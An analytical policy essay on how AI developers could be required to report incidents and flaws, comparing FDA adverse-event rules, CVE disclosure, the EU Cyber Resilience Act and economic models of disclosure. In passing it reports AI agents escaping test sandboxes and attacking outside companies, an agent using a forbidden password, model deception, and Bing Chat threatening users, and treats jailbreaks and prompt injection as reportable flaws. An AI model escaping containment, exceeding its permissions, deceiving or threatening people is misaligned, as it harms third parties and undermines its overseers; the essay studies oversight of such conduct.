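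Drug trials also offer a better version of California's exclusion for evaluations. When a trial measures deaths as its main result, the sponsor normally reports them as the trial's protocol describes, without a separate urgent report for each. But the sponsor must still urgently report a death if evidence suggests that the drug caused it, for example through a severe allergic reaction. Under a similar rule, a developer testing a model's hacking ability could record successful attacks inside the test environment as ordinary results, but would have to report an attack on a real company.

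Both FDA rules also state that a report is not necessarily an admission that the product caused harm. A similar clause for AI developers would only partly address their fear of lawsuits, because a company could still deny responsibility but the clause would not stop a plaintiff from using the facts in the report.

### A model report as the baseline

Judging whether an event is unexpected requires a written baseline, and general-purpose AI has no standard equivalent of the investigator's brochure. The closest document is the report, often called a system card, that developers commonly publish with a new model to describe test results and known risks. It has a date and predates most public use, so a regulator could compare later events with it.

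A developer could fill the document with vague warnings so that nothing would be unexpected. The drug rule's requirements on specificity and severity would prevent much of this. A statement that "the model sometimes exceeds its instructions" would not cover 20 false visa applications on a government website, just as a warning about hepatitis does not cover the death of liver tissue. A general remark that AI agents sometimes escape from test environments would not make an escape expected either, unless the document described this model doing so.

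Such a rule would also give developers a reason to disclose more, because leaving a risk out of the report would make a later event reportable. A trigger based on contradicting a published claim would not give them that reason.

Timing is a bigger problem, because a report published at release would never have covered the research prototype that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI never intended to release it. When there is no brochure, the drug rule uses the risk information in the trial plan or elsewhere in the sponsor's application to the FDA. An AI law could similarly require a developer to write a short internal risk document, with a copy for the regulator, before giving a new model access to tools. The developer would have to date each version, because otherwise it could add a risk after an incident and call the incident expected.

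Rates are also hard to compare. A brochure can list how often a reaction occurs at a given dose, but a model's rate of deception varies with the test. A rise from 1% to 3% may therefore not mean the model is more dangerous. A rule requiring developers to report increased rates would work only for tests they repeat under the same conditions.

The most serious objection to an unexpectedness test is that it can exempt a known danger. If a developer disclosed in a report that a model had broken out of its sandbox and attacked other companies, the next such attack would be expected, and a rule copied from drug trials might not require an urgent report. The FDA avoids this for devices by requiring reports of injuries even when the label predicted them. An AI rule could do the same for attacks on outside systems and other serious harm, and use unexpectedness only to decide whether a lesser event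 needs a prompt report or can wait for a periodic count.

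## Vulnerability disclosure and reportable flaws in AI models

In software security, a weakness can be a vulnerability even if everyone expected it. The main catalogue of vulnerabilities is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a voluntary international programme that gives each publicly disclosed one its own identifier so that companies and researchers know they are discussing the same flaw.

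### How the CVE programme decides

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on 25 August, defines a vulnerability in two parts. The first covers weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that the attacker can read data, change it or stop the system working. The second covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability.

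Organisations called numbering authorities apply this definition, and many of them make the products in question. The maker gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and the maker refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, a body higher in the programme must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the flaw is still secret and the maker denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder must go through a dispute procedure. Makers therefore have more control over unpublished flaws. An email about the rules, sent to the programme's board list and preserved by The Mail Archive, urges every company to become a numbering authority "so they can control the message".

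Other rules limit this control. Numbering authorities should accept a maker's admission that a vulnerability exists, but they have no matching rule for denials. An authority that can't reach a clear decision should assign an identifier anyway.

Severity is a separate question. Authorities can add a score to a CVE record, as We Speak CVE's *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, the programme's podcast, explains, but a flaw does not need a minimum score to get an identifier. The usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. Its basic score combines how easy the flaw is to exploit with its effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) scores prompt injection (planted commands) at 7.5, or "high". The flaw gets the maximum for ease of exploitation, 3.89, and a high value, 0.56, for one of the three effects.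 Under version 3.1 of the system, the calculation is:

6.42 × 0.56 + 3.89 = 7.49, rounded up to 7.5

The calculation does not include the number of people who use the product or any harm outside the three effects. A chatbot that explained how to make a nerve agent to anyone who asked would score zero, because it would leak no private data, alter nothing and keep running.

### Telling the maker first

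Publishing a flaw as soon as it is found alerts attackers as well as users. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately, waits while the maker prepares a fix, and then agrees with the maker on a publication date. The CVE programme's rules list common elements of disclosure policies, including reasonable attempts to reach the maker, expected response times and an embargo period, but the programme does not impose a policy. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that disclosure by outsiders greatly speeds up the release of fixes. One likely reason is that a maker who expects publication has a deadline.

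The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to government bodies, which coordinated disclosure does not by itself involve. It covers "products with digital elements", such as apps, computer programs and baby monitors. Most of its obligations begin in December 2027, but the reporting duty in Article 14 has applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers report through a single online platform to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, confirmed on 14 September that the platform was live. Organisations that support open-source software must also report, to the extent that they are involved in developing a product, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*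 (2026).

### The two triggers in Article 14

An actively exploited vulnerability is one thing that triggers reporting. The definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* requires "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" in a system without the owner's permission. *Actively exploited vulnerability*, an online explainer, points out that a flaw a company finds in its own tests, or hears about from a well-meaning researcher, does not qualify without evidence of malicious use.

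The other trigger is a severe incident affecting a product's security. It is broader because an incident can be severe if it merely "could affect" the product's security, as the law firm Freshfields notes. SAFECode, a software industry group, advises companies to consider whether an incident has affected their development, build or update processes in a way that could increase the risk to users. If an intruder gained control of the server that sends out a company's updates, the company might have to report it before any customer received a malicious update. This trigger is similar to the EU Code of Practice's category of serious cybersecurity breaches.

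Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, the final report is due within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, and within a month for a severe incident.

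Suppose a customer complains at noon on 1 October that someone has broken in through a company's video-call app, and engineers become reasonably sure of it at noon on 3 October. If the company became aware on 3 October, the early warning is due by noon on 4 October and the notification by noon on 6 October. If a patch is ready on 20 October, the final report is due by 3 November.

The Commission's non-binding guidance supports counting from 3 October. It treats a manufacturer as aware once an initial assessment has reached a reasonable degree of certainty, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard writes in *CRA reporting obligations* that a customer complaint or media report "starts the clock", which a cautious company might take to mean 1 October. The platform cannot settle the matter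 because, when it opened, it had no field for when the manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability. A regulator that suspects a late report will have to ask for the company's own records.

The guidance, as quoted by TechTarget, also makes the short deadlines easier to meet because it calls for companies to update their notifications as they learn more. Article 14 does not require manufacturers to search their old products for exploited flaws, but they must report any they learn about, even in products they no longer support.

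### What a duty based on exploitation misses

If a company knows of 100 vulnerabilities in its products and has reliable evidence that attackers have used three, Article 14 requires it to report those three. This keeps the number of reports manageable. At least one attacker usually already knows about each reported flaw, so telling the authorities reveals less.

The drawback is that the authorities learn nothing about the other 97 flaws until someone is hacked or hurt. Attackers who left no traces may already be using some of them. A company with poor monitoring will find less reliable evidence, and so have fewer reports to make, than a careful competitor with the same flaws.

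This trigger also fits AI models badly because whether it applies can depend on how users access the model. The Act applies to software that users obtain and run on their own side, but not to software that "executes remotely and is merely accessed," according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. A chatbot that people visit on a website therefore appears to be outside the Act. The Act does cover an installed phone app, along with any remote processing the app needs to work. A flaw in the same model could therefore be reportable if attackers exploited it through the app, but not if they exploited it through the website.

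Read literally, Article 14 could never cover misuse by someone who defeats a downloadable model's safeguards on their own computer, however dangerous the result. That person owns the system, so they have not exploited it without the owner's permission.

It is also unclear whether "malicious actor" could include an AI agent that nobody directed to attack. If an agent broke into a company through a flaw in its firewall while trying to finish an ordinary task, the firewall's manufacturer could argue that no malicious actor was involved. The US guidance on control incidents, by contrast, excludes actions that an attacker directed.

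### Is a safeguard bypass a vulnerability?

Under the CVE rules, the type of technology cannot be the only reason to assign or refuse an identifier, so AI flaws are eligible in principle. Whether a jailbreak (a safeguard bypass) qualifies depends on what the safeguard protects.

A prompt that makes a company's assistant reveal another customer's files damages confidentiality, even if the attacker used ordinary language instead of computer code. A prompt that makes a chatbot give its own user instructions for a weapon does not affect anyone's data or account. The developer may have a policy against such answers, but the rules refer to a *security* policy. They also advise against treating a bypass of "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Most model safeguards are imperfect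 in this sense, but a prompt that defeated a safeguard on almost every subject would be some evidence that the technique itself does not work.

Companies draw a similar line when they decide which flaws they will pay people to report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors as of August 2025. Of these vendors, 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks. The table lists particular flaws and how the vendors that mentioned each one treated it.

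| Flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its secrets by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confidently false answers) | 1 | 6 |

These are small numbers, but the pattern is consistent. Vendors accept flaws that threaten data, accounts or their own intellectual property, and more often exclude flaws in what a model tells its user. Anthropic is an exception because it runs a bounty programme for jailbreaks. Some vendors also accept reports of excluded problems through a separate form or email address, but don't pay for them.

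Seven vendors excluded some AI flaws because they considered the behaviour expected, and eight did so because the flaws had too little demonstrable impact. Google argued that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and may be impossible to prevent completely. In its policy, OpenAI described model safety problems as unsuitable for a bounty programme because they are not separate flaws that it can fix directly.

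These are reasonable grounds for not paying a bounty, since a company that paid for every successful jailbreak could spend a great deal on slightly different versions of the same trick. They are weaker grounds for not telling a regulator. Google's point about the user's own session holds for an offensive joke, but instructions for a weapon can hurt people who have never used the model. The government may also need to know about a flaw that nobody can fix soon, because it will have to rely on other protections in the meantime.

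A reporting rule could treat safeguard bypasses as a separate category, without first deciding whether they are vulnerabilities. It would need to separate serious bypasses from trivial ones, and it could do so by whether a bypass undermines the developer's reasons for releasing the model. For example, if a developer judged a model safe to release because a filter blocks help with biological weapons, a reliable way around that filter would count as serious, but a prompt that gets the model to swear would not.

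### Standard reports for AI flaws

In 2025, Shayne Longpre and many co-authors proposed a broader approach, with standard reports for AI flaws, legal protection for good-faith researchers and a system for passing reports to every affected company. Their definition of a flaw, which Longpre and colleagues repeat in the 2026 paper, resembles the second half of the CVE definition, but the policy that a flaw lets someone violate can concern safety or "other undesirable effects" as well as security. The table applies three definitions to five invented events.

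| Event | CVE vulnerability | Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act | Longpre's "flaw" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text makes an installed assistant send a user's files to a criminal | Yes | Yes, given reliable evidence | Yes |
| A prompt defeats a chatbot website's safeguard against weapons instructions | Probably not | No, because the software runs remotely | Yes |
| A person does the same to a downloaded model on their own computer | Probably not | Probably not, because the attacker owns the system | Yes |
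| An agent uses a forbidden password in an internal test, with no attacker | No, because the test system is not a public product | No | Yes |
| A chatbot invents a court case | No | No | Yes, if it breaks a policy on accuracy |

The CVE rules advise against assigning identifiers to products that were never publicly available, so a flaw in a research prototype, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, would not normally get one. The broad definition covers such a flaw, but it also covers almost anything a developer would prefer its model not to do. It is useful for collecting reports but, like the OECD's "hazard", too broad for a legal duty without a further test of severity.

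FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form, puts much of the proposal into practice. Reporters first answer whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess or submit. Their answers determine the later questions. The form can have up to 30 fields, but only six are required. Reporters can then send the report to several developers, databases and security agencies at once.

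Longpre and colleagues designed the form after surveying 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts. The systems asked for between seven and 53 pieces of information. To identify the model, most asked only for its name, although developers said they also need to know the version, how the user accessed it and the user's location. A model can behave differently through an app than through a developer's programming interface, so engineers who receive a report without these details may test the wrong setup.

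AI flaws are also hard to find in vulnerability databases. Longpre and colleagues count only two CVE entries related to machine learning. That is far too low under any ordinary definition, because *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* lists separate entries for direct and indirect prompt injection and several more for other flaws in systems built on language models. The counts differ partly because of how databases describe such flaws. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) studied security advisories on GitHub and found that the standard categories capture the mistake in the code but not the model's part in the attack. For example, if a program runs whatever code a model writes, the advisory may record unsafe code execution without mentioning that an attacker could trigger it through a prompt. A regulator searching for AI flaws would miss that advisory, much as it would miss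 many AI products in medical device databases that do not label them.

### Two failures in 1,000 attempts

Five vendors in Piao and colleagues' study excluded some AI flaws because they could not reproduce them. Reproducing a flaw is a sensible test for ordinary software, where the same input normally gives the same result. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a real flaw may not appear when an engineer checks for it.

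Suppose a researcher finds that a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in 2 of 1,000 attempts. If the true rate is 0.2%, an engineer who repeats the test 100 times has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). The engineer would need about 1,500 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once. A company that closes reports after a few failed attempts to reproduce them will dismiss most flaws of this kind.

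The flaw looks minor in the test, but over 10 million similar conversations it would appear about 20,000 times:

0.002 × 10,000,000 = 20,000

As with the three failures in the password test, the true rate is uncertain. It could plausibly be between 0.02% and 0.7%, or about 2,400 to 72,000 dangerous answers. Even 2,400 would matter if patients followed the advice.

A severity rule should multiply a flaw's failure rate by the number of similar uses, which gives a figure that a regulator can compare across products. A rule based only on the rate, such as one requiring reports of failures above 1%, would leave out the medical chatbot but include a research tool that gave the same advice in 100 of its 200 conversations. A rule based only on scale would cover every flaw in a popular product, including one that appeared twice in 10 million conversations. A severity rule must also take account of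 the harm each failure does, since 20,000 spelling mistakes are less serious than one fatal dose.

Estimating the scale of a flaw requires the number of *similar* uses. If a chatbot has a billion conversations a month but only 10 million concern doses of medicine, using the larger number would overstate the scale of a dosing flaw a hundredfold. Only the developer is likely to have the right figure, so an outside researcher can report how often the flaw occurs in such conversations but seldom how many it affects in total.

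Deliberate attacks need a different calculation, because an attacker can keep trying. At a success rate of 0.2%, a program that sent the same prompt repeatedly would succeed after 500 attempts on average, unless the developer noticed and blocked it. For a safeguard against weapons instructions, one success may be enough, so a low success rate should carry little weight if attempts are easy to repeat. The standard severity score reflects success rates only crudely. If a scorer treated the unreliability of the prompt injection above as "high" attack complexity, the score would fall from 7.5 to 5.9, whether the attack worked half the time or once in a million attempts.

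### Secrecy and unfixed flaws

Coordinated disclosure is designed for flaws that can be fixed before the embargo ends. Many AI flaws may have no complete fix, only retraining or a filter that blocks some versions of the attack. If publication had to wait for a complete fix, it might never happen. Publishing early is also riskier for AI flaws than for most software flaws, because a working jailbreak can be text that anyone can copy without technical skill.

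Reports to a government carry a similar risk on a larger scale. Before the EU platform opened, cyberresilienceact.eu (2026) warned that a register of exploited and often unfixed flaws is "an extraordinary target" for attackers. To limit this risk, an EU regulation reproduced by Springlex (2026) lets the national team that first receives a notification delay passing it to other countries' teams, but only for as long as is "strictly necessary". FLARE-AI reduces the risk by not storing reports centrally, although every recipient still has a copy.

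Keeping flaws secret can also cause harm. Some jailbreaks work on models from several companies, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. If a researcher tells only one company, the others may stay exposed for months while attackers discover the same jailbreak independently. Hospitals and banks that build products on a model cannot add their own protections against a flaw they don't know about. The flaw may not stay secret anyway, since many people post jailbreaks on social media.

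Most of the danger in disclosing a flaw comes from the working prompt, which a regulator seldom needs at first. A developer could report the model and version, the safeguard that failed, how often the attack succeeds and how many similar uses the model has, while keeping the prompt for inspection on request. Other developers would need the prompt to test their own models, and could receive it through a restricted channel between security teams before any public notice. If the prompt is already circulating online, withholding it protects little, and the report should go to everyone affected at once. Yet of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only those of Google and the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that coordinates disclosure, asked whether the flaw was already public.

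## How vague definitions affect what developers report

A developer that finds a way around a safeguard or gets an unexpected test result usually decides for itself whether a reporting rule covers the finding. Critics of vague rules argue that this makes it too easy not to report, because a company can conclude, in good faith or bad, that nothing it found is reportable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the lack of a shared definition of a reportable incident among the main obstacles to useful reporting. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that uncertainty about liability and compliance can discourage organisations from reporting fully.

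Whether a company in doubt reports a finding depends on what it expects to lose by reporting and by staying silent. The criticism assumes it will stay silent, but sponsors of cancer drug trials, who also work under a standard that requires judgment, send the FDA far more reports than it can use.

### When reporting pays

Suppose a developer holds a finding that may or may not be reportable, and cares only about money. If it stays silent, there is a chance *d* that the finding surfaces anyway, perhaps through a journalist, an employee or another company's logs. There is then a chance *q* that a regulator or court decides that the developer should have reported it. In that case the developer loses *F*, which covers the fine, legal costs and lost business. Reporting costs *C*, which covers staff time, official scrutiny and any lawsuits that draw on the report. The developer reports when

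d × q × F > C

A clear definition puts *q* close to 0 or 1, while a vague one leaves it in between. The value of *d* is 0.2 throughout the table.

| Situation | F | C | Expected loss from silence | Decision | Lowest q at which reporting pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large loss, costly report | $10 million | $1 million | $0.6 million if q = 0.3; $2 million if q = 1 | Silent at 0.3, reports at 1 | 50% |
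| Small loss, costly report | $1 million | $1 million | $0.2 million even if q = 1 | Silent | None |
| Large loss, cheap report | $10 million | $50,000 | $100,000 if q = 0.05 | Reports | 2.5% |

In the top row, the developer stays silent because the definition is vague, and a clearer one would produce a report. In the middle row, it stays silent even when it is certain that the rule applies, so a clearer definition would not lead it to report. In the bottom row, it reports even though it thinks there is only a 1 in 20 chance that the rule covers the finding. If that estimate is right, the regulator receives 19 unnecessary reports for every required one.

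Unless the company also fears for its reputation, the middle row resembles California, where the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. In the EU, a developer with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. If it expected the maximum fine and reporting cost it €1 million, it should report whenever *q* exceeds 1.7%. The same vague phrase could therefore lead a developer to report nothing in California and too much in the EU. But regulators seldom impose the maximum. If the developer expected a fine of 1% of the maximum, or €3 million, its expected loss from not reporting would be at most €600,000, so it would again report nothing.

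The model treats *d*, *q* and *F* as separate, but a vague definition may reduce all three. A regulator that expects a long argument in court may settle for less, as the EPA did with DuPont. An employee who sees an incident may not realise that the developer had to report it, and so may not complain when it doesn't. The model therefore probably understates how much vagueness encourages silence. But a higher chance of exposure can make up for poor wording. If *d* were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the developer in the top row would report even at *q* = 0.3, because its expected loss from silence would be $1.5 million.

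How much a developer loses by reporting, *C*, also depends on the kind of finding. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), reporting systems may work better for risks that the reporter shares an interest in revealing. If foreign hackers steal a developer's model weights, the developer may want the government's help, so *C* could be low or even negative. A developer has much less to gain from reporting that its own agents attacked another company. Arnold and Llerena add that while reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that do not. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also saw liability as a basic obstacle to disclosure.

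Not every company makes this calculation. One that wants to obey the law might report whenever it thinks the rule more likely than not applies, whatever the fine. A vague definition still matters to such a company, because staff who would prefer not to report need only lower their estimate of the chance that the rule applies from 55% to 45%, and they may do so without noticing. Under a clear definition they might have to lower it from 95%, which is hard to do in good faith.

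### Slight and severe uncertainty

Economists have studied a similar problem in accident law. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, consider someone whose activity is profitable but harms others, such as a railroad whose sparks may set fire to nearby fields. The railroad must choose how much risk to run before a court sets the legal limit, knowing only how likely each possible limit is. They assume that the railroad maximizes its expected profit.

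Uncertainty pulls the railroad in two directions. A court might set a lenient limit and let it off, which is a reason to take less care. But each extra precaution also reduces the chance that the court holds it liable at all, which is a reason to take more. Let *x* be the level of risk, *L(x)* the expected harm and *P(x)* the chance of liability. If a liable railroad must pay for all the harm, its incentive to go beyond the socially best level *x\** is

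[1 − P(x\*)] × L′(x\*) − P′(x\*) × L(x\*)

The first term is the chance of escaping liability times the extra harm from slightly more risk. The second term, which is subtracted, is how fast the chance of liability rises with risk, times the total harm. The railroad takes too little care if the result is positive and too much if it is negative. If the court instead charged only for harm above the legal limit, the second term would disappear, and uncertainty would always lead to too little care.

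Fines for failing to report rarely match the harm, so it is more realistic to model AI reporting with a fixed fine. Suppose a developer has 100 events, ranked by severity from 1 to 100, and each report costs it $15,000. The law requires it to report every event above a certain severity. If it withholds any of these, the regulator always finds out and charges a single fine of $1 million.

| Where the line could be | Cheapest policy | Reports filed | Total cost |
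|---|---|---|---|
| At 50, for certain | Report every event above 50 | 50 | $750,000 |
| Anywhere from 40 to 60, all equally likely | Report every event above 40 | 60 | $900,000 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 100, all equally likely | Report nothing and pay the fine | 0 | $1 million |

When the definition is slightly vague and the line lies between 40 and 60, reporting one more event reduces the chance of a fine by five percentage points. That reduction is worth $50,000, so the developer files extra reports until it is safe from the fine. When the definition is so vague that the line could be anywhere, one more report reduces the chance by only one point. That is worth $10,000, which is less than the report costs, so the developer reports nothing. A separate fine for each withheld event would make withholding less attractive in both cases.

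Calfee and Craswell calculate that the best fixed fine is L′(x\*) ÷ P′(x\*), the extra harm from slightly more risk divided by the resulting rise in the chance of liability. If a vaguer standard makes that chance rise more slowly, the fine has to be larger to have the same effect. In that case, a legislature that adopts a vague definition and a low fine weakens deterrence in two ways.

*Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), by the law professors Scott Baker and Alex Raskolnikov, concludes that more uncertainty hurts firms when larger departures from the law are more likely to lead to enforcement. AI incidents probably fit this pattern, because an attack on another company is more likely to come to light than a bad test result. A vague rule should therefore worry a developer more after an attack than after a bad test result, even if the wording is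 equally unclear about both.

### Banks that report too much

US banks must tell the government about any transaction they consider "suspicious". *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) explains that the word is vague on purpose, so that money launderers cannot plan around it and banks have to keep improving their methods. A bank can be fined for failing to file a report but not for filing an unnecessary one.

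In Takáts's model, a bank that monitors a transaction gets a warning sign that is usually but not always right. It cannot prove later what it saw, and its report tells the government only that it was suspicious, not how suspicious. Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose 10% of transactions are money laundering and the warning sign is right 80% of the time. The chance of laundering is then about 31% when the sign appears and 2.7% when it does not. If monitoring a transaction costs $500, filing a report costs $1,000 and the government investigates 10% of unreported transactions, the bank's behaviour depends on the fine:

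- below about $95,000, monitoring does not pay, and the bank reports nothing;
- between about $95,000 and $370,000, the bank monitors and reports only the transactions with a warning sign;
- above about $370,000, it reports everything, because even a 2.7% chance of laundering is too risky to leave out.

A government that receives reports about everything learns no more about where to look than one that receives no reports. Takáts therefore recommends lower fines, or a fee for each report, when banks send the authorities too many reports.

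US data are consistent with this account. The agency that collects the reports fined institutions $0.1 million in 2002 for failing to file required reports, and $35 million in 2004. Annual filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Banks were working with the word "suspicious" throughout, and the number of reports rose with the fines, as the simple model would predict. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The attacks of September 2001 also changed the government's priorities, so the figures do not prove that the extra reports caused the decline.

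More pressure does not always produce worse reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compares changes between groups of Italian banks before and after on-site inspections, to separate the effect of an inspection from general trends. Inspections led banks to report more, especially when the authorities followed up with action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

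Takáts's result also depends on the assumption that a report cannot convey how strong the suspicion is. An AI developer could attach logs, a severity rating and its own doubts, which a regulator could use to sort the reports. But the "short and plain statement" that California, New York and Illinois require is closer to the bank's report, which contains only a warning.

### What outsiders infer from silence

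In theory, companies might disclose bad news even if no law required it. If customers know that a developer has a test result but has not published it, they will suspect that the result is terrible. A developer with a merely poor result should then publish it to avoid that suspicion, and so should every other company except the one with the worst result. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this reasoning fails when outsiders do not know whether a company has anything to disclose.

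Suppose a safety test scores models from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Customers know that half of all developers run the test, but not which ones, and they value a model by the score they expect it to have. A developer that ran the test will hide any score below about 41. Customers who see no score expect about 41, because some of these models are untested and average 50, while the others have hidden scores that average about 21. If 90% of developers ran the test, customers would expect a lower score when they saw none, and a developer would hide only scores below about 24.

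Dye assumes that a company can stay silent but cannot lie, that it cannot prove it has no information, and that outsiders draw sensible conclusions from silence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers keep much of what they learn from internal evaluations private, so the uncertainty outsiders face in Dye's model is realistic for AI. If a company publishes nothing about a danger, customers cannot tell whether it found a problem, found none or never looked.

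Real people may be even less suspicious than Dye's model assumes. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. One player saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The other player then guessed the number. The second player earned more for an accurate guess, while the first earned more when the guess was high. If everyone reasoned perfectly, only players with a 1 would have any reason to stay silent.

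Players disclosed good numbers and withheld bad ones. How much they withheld depended on how they expected guessers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence. For example, if players hide only 1s and 2s, a hidden number averages 1.5, so a guess of 2.5 rewards them for hiding it. People who judge AI companies rarely find out what a silent developer was hiding, so they are closer to the guessers without feedback, although a laboratory game leaves out lawyers, reputations and large sums of money.

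A developer can benefit from not reporting an incident even when the incident is publicly known. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened users after its February 2023 launch, and that Microsoft never published a report on what happened. Users could see the threats but not what the company had learned about their cause.

### Duties that discourage testing

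A duty to disclose findings can also reduce the number of findings. In 1985 Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite analysed the case of a seller that can cheaply test its product when buyers cannot see whether it has done so. Without a duty to disclose, buyers treat silence as a sign of a bad result, so the seller tests the product and publishes the result. With a duty, a silent seller can credibly claim to have no results, since a law-abiding seller with results would have published them. The seller may then prefer not to test. The argument assumes that sellers obey the disclosure law and that no law requires testing.

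In Steven Shavell's 1994 model, which adds the cost of obtaining information, a fall in testing can be an improvement. Sellers that can hide bad results may test too much, because a test might raise their price and can never lower it. A duty to disclose removes this advantage. But Shavell considers information that matters to a buyer and a seller, and an AI model's dangers may fall on other people, such as the customers of a company that an agent attacks. The developer gains little by discovering those dangers, so it may test too little even without a duty to disclose.

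Suppose a test costs $100,000 and saves a developer $400,000 by catching faults early. Without a reporting duty, the developer would run it. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the test produces a reportable finding, and that reporting would cost $5 million in delays, scrutiny and lawsuits. The expected cost of the test rises to $600,000:

$100,000 + 0.1 × $5,000,000 = $600,000

The developer would skip the test, although it would still run it if reporting cost only $2 million.

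Clearer wording could make companies more likely to avoid tests that might produce reportable results. Under a vague rule, a company can run a test and argue afterwards that the result was not reportable. If a precise rule prevents that argument, some companies will skip the test. A vague rule can also discourage testing, because a cautious company may fear that almost any result will be reportable.

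Arnold and Llerena apply the argument directly to AI. If a company has to report only if it carries out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company has an incentive to skip it or do it less thoroughly. California's duty to send summaries of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use has this weakness. Developers do have other reasons to test, since they want products that work and agents that don't attack anyone. A reporting duty is therefore most likely to discourage tests for dangers that would mainly hurt outsiders.

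### Cyberattacks that companies kept quiet

Evidence from real companies is stronger for cyberattacks than for AI. US securities rules require listed companies to disclose attacks that "materially" damage their business, and the company is the first to judge what is material. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the accounting researchers Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, summarizes a study comparing attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that outsiders exposed.

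The full study covers 276 attacks on 156 companies between 2010 and 2015. The researchers counted an attack as withheld if the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it, and an outsider then revealed it.

| Group | Attacks | Average share price change over three days | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed by the company | 143 | −0.3% | −0.7% |
| Withheld, then exposed | 47 | −1.5% | −3.6% |

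In the remaining 86 cases, companies treated the attack as immaterial after outsiders had found it.

The larger falls suggest that companies hid the more serious attacks. Investors may also have been punishing the secrecy itself, but the result held when the researchers adjusted for this. Companies' own damage estimates were also higher for withheld attacks (1.8% of market value) than for disclosed ones (0.6%), but only 32 estimates were available for the two groups, and a gap of that size could be due to chance. The study also cannot include attacks that nobody exposed. If outsiders find large attacks more easily than small ones, the exposed cases will look worse than withheld attacks in general.

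The researchers used Dye's model to estimate how suspicious investors had to be before a company would speak up. In the model, a company hides any loss beyond a certain size. If losses are spread evenly up to that limit, the average disclosed loss is half of it, which puts the limit at twice 0.72%, or 1.44%. A company at the limit gains nothing by staying silent, because investors have already marked its shares down by the same amount. That markdown is the chance of a hidden attack times the average hidden loss of 3.56%, so the chance is

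1.44% ÷ 3.56% ≈ 40%

On this estimate, companies disclosed an attack only when investors already saw about a 40% chance that one had happened. The figure is rough because it depends on the assumption about how losses are spread.

Other results suggest that *d*, the chance of exposure, matters. An average of 14 financial analysts followed companies that disclosed their attacks, compared with 10 for those that withheld them. Companies that withheld attacks also tended to have weaker corporate governance.

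Companies that kept quiet about an attack most often said it was immaterial. Amir, Levi and Livne think the real reason was probably fear of lawsuits, which follow almost every disclosed attack. If so, these companies used a vague word as an excuse. But the motive is the researchers' inference, and the 86 attacks that companies treated as immaterial were less severe on average than the disclosed ones, so many companies seem to have used the word correctly.

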